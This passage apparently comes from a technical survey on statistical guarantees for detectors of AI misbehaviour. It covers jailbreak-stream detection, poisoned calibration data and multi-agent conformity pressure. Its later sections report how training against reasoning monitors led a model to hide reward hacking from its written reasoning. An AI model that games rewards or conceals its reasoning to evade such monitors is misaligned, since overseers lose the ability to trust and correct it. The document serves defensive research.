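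In practice, the operator has to estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that later work found the original formal guarantee invalid, although the method had performed well in experiments. A corrected version adds further safety margins, but these often make its answers trivial. A detector with the same problem would flag everything. The paper's own method instead uses neural network verification programs to calculate how far the output can move, without adding noise.

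Even a valid correction can cause many more false alarms. By the bell-curve estimate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has a false-alarm rate of 25% at a 5% miss rate. If an attacker can lower scores by half a standard deviation, the corrected threshold raises the false-alarm rate to 43%, and a full standard deviation raises it to about 62%.

#### Why text has no obvious limit

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that Gaussian noise protects against all changes within a certain straight-line distance of the original input. This distance suits images, because changing every pixel very slightly leaves the picture looking the same. Words can't be changed slightly in the way pixels can, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning even though a complete rewording can preserve it.

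Noise can also work with binary data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes a version that flips some of the values at random. An operator could represent a text by the words it contains and limit how many the attacker may change. But people who write their own requests don't have to stay close to any earlier text. They need to preserve the harmful purpose, and nobody has a distance measure that captures it reliably.

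Measuring the distance between embeddings doesn't solve this, because two requests for the same harmful information may be far apart. A limit is more plausible when the attacker controls only a small, known part of the input, such as one short field in a form.

### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker may also influence the calibration set, especially if the operator keeps adding cases from real traffic. The robust methods cover one form of this. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) includes a theorem that covers limited changes to either new inputs or calibration inputs. If no calibration score can move by more than $M$, the threshold can't either, so the operator can lower the threshold by $M$.

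When the attacker controls only a few cases but can change them completely, the operator can correct for the attack by counting those cases. With 199 known cases and a 5% target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If an attacker replaces the five lowest-scoring cases with high-scoring ones, the threshold moves up to the original fifteenth-lowest score, and the miss rate rises to 15/200, or 7.5%.

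An operator who suspects up to $m$ altered cases can use the score at position $k-m$ instead of $k$. Here that is the fifth-lowest score, and using it restores the 5% bound but causes more false alarms. With ten altered cases, no position is left, and the detector has to flag everything. A strict target is therefore easy to disrupt, since ten cases are only 5% of the calibration set.

Adding cases has less effect than replacing them. In this example, an attacker would have to add 100 high-scoring cases to raise the miss rate to 7.5%. But adding cases may be easier than altering the operator's records, so the operator should limit how many calibration cases can come from any one user or group.

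All of these corrections require a limit on the attacker's influence. The operator also has to protect the clean data, because misbehaviour hidden in it usually makes a detector miss more cases.

### Testing for a new source of attacks

An operator who cannot bound misses for a new attack method may still be able to notice that one has appeared. Qian and colleagues test this on a stream of attack prompts. A source is an attack method used against a particular model. Their null hypothesis is that the current prompts come from one of the known sources:

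$$H_0: Q \in \{P_1, \dots, P_K\}$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of the current prompts and $P_1$ to $P_K$ are those of the known sources. A switch from one known source to another does not count as a new source.

The test uses the model's activations from before the model replies, compressed to at most 32 dimensions. For each source $k$, it computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of the new prompt from that source's training prompts. It ranks this distance among those of $n_k$ calibration prompts from the same source, which gives a conformal p-value $p_k$. A small $p_k$ means the prompt would be unusual for source $k$. A prompt from one known source will often look unusual for the others, so the test needs evidence against every source.

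Qian and colleagues built two detectors from these p-values. Persist-3 averages $-\ln p_k$ over the latest ten prompts for each source and takes the lowest average. It raises an alarm if that lowest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. SR-DKW accumulates evidence over the whole stream, after correcting for the limited number of calibration prompts.

One evaluation covered 11 attack methods on four models, with each method treated in turn as the new one. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the new source halfway through. The thresholds were set using known sources only.

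| Detector | New sources detected | False alarms, one known source | False alarms, switch between known sources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 64.8% | 0 of 1,835 | 0.3% |

SR-DKW detected more new sources than Persist-3, but it still missed the new source in 35% of streams after 500 prompts from it. The estimates are uncertain because there were only 11 methods. The 95% intervals for the detection rates run from 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and from 49% to 79% for SR-DKW.

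#### Why the test bounds false alarms only

The operator has calibration prompts from every known source, so the rank argument limits how often a prompt from one of them looks unusual for its own source. Qian and colleagues use this setting to bound the false alarms of Persist-3. With $\tau$ for the threshold and $\mu$ for the average of $-\ln p_k$ on prompts from the true source $k$, the chance of an alarm at a given moment is at most

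$$\exp\left(\frac{-22(\tau-\mu)^2}{(\ln(n_k+1))^2}\right)$$

as long as $\tau$ is greater than $\mu$ and the latest 12 prompts all come from that source. The bound is loose. In some shorter tests, the threshold was 2.39. With 100 calibration prompts per source, $\mu$ would be about 0.97, and the formula would limit false alarms only to about 13% at any one moment. Qian and colleagues also point out that choosing the threshold from validation data doesn't by itself guarantee a particular false-alarm rate.

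Qian and colleagues' theorem guarantees frequent detection of a new source only if its prompts look unusual enough for every known source. Nobody can check this condition for a source they haven't seen. Qian and colleagues also prove that if a new source produces the same distribution of p-values as a known one, no detector based on those p-values can tell them apart. In the experiments, the distance to the nearest known source had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate across the 11 methods.

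The theorems also assume that the prompts are independent of the detector's calibration and threshold, so they don't cover attackers who adapt to the detector.

#### Adding the test to existing guardrails

The test could still help as a second layer. Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B, including 1,729 that had succeeded against the unguarded model. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The researchers assumed this review would prevent any harm.

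| Guardrail | Attacks blocked, guardrail alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

At least half of the successful attacks still got through. The streams contained only attack prompts, so the experiment does not show how often the test would interrupt ordinary users. An operator would first have to decide how to group prompts into streams, for example by account.

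### Pressure from other agents

An attacker can sometimes change a model's scores without changing the question. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated sets of possible answers so that 90% would contain the correct one. The models answered alone during calibration, but in the test they saw messages before answering in which other agents all supported the same wrong answer.

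The experiment used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the share of answer sets that contained the correct answer. The last two rows use the average of the four models' probabilities.

| Questions | Answering alone | Other agents all wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| All, each model separately | 90% | 74% |
| All, models combined | 90% | 76% |
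| Tenth of questions just above the confidence threshold, models combined | 87% | 47% |

These are error rates for answer sets, not miss rates for a detector, but a detector that relies on the model's own uncertainty could have the same problem. If other agents persuade a model to repeat a wrong answer confidently, its semantic entropy will fall, and a detector that flags high entropy could miss the error.

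Hu and Su argue that the average can hide the damage. An overall rate of 76% would worry any operator who measured it against a 90% target, so their better example is an attacker who targets only the tenth of questions on which the models are least confident. The rate for those questions falls from 92% to 52%, while the overall rate falls only from 90% to 86%. The attacker can do this without knowing the correct answers, but the operator needs them to measure either rate.

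The effect also appeared in a system that acts by itself when the answer set contains a single answer and otherwise asks a human. When the other agents changed the combined models' top answer from right to wrong, the system acted on the wrong answer 12% of the time. With the larger Qwen2.5 32B, it did so 71% of the time. Models varied a lot. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma 9B stayed at 90% overall, while Qwen2.5 7B fell to 61%.

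Reweighting the calibration questions does not help, because the questions have not changed. Treating the other agents' messages as part of the input and reweighting those would not help either, because the attacker writes the messages and can change them after seeing the correction. As Hu and Su point out, this leaves no fixed distribution to correct for.

Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored the 90% rate by making the answer sets larger. The system then acted by itself on only 4% of questions, compared with 45% under normal conditions. The operator would also have to anticipate the kind of pressure the attacker will use.

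### Training against a detector

Training can produce the same problem without an attacker. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector raises an alarm, training favours any behaviour that avoids alarms. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways that score lower. Either change reduces alarms, so the developers can't tell from the alarms alone which one has happened. A threshold calibrated before this training loses its guarantee, because the detector has partly shaped the later cases.

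Detectors that read a model's written reasoning are particularly exposed to this. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that they can be far more effective than detectors that see only actions and outputs. One of its tests looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Adding the detector to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents when optimization was light.

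Google used a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

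A detector that catches every shortcut the model mentions and no others would have missed 11.2% of shortcuts at the start of training and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the direct pressure caused the drop, although other differences between the two runs could also explain the result.

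Keeping the detector out of the reward may not be enough. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists other reasons reasoning may become harder to monitor, including length penalties and indirect pressure from other stages of training. Developers also apply some pressure when they compare several versions of a model and release the one that raises the fewest alarms.

After any such training or selection, the operator needs new examples of misbehaviour from the current model to restore the bound. The operator must find them without relying on the detector, which will miss the cases that training has taught the model to hide. Google could measure the unmentioned shortcuts because the solutions themselves contained signs of them.
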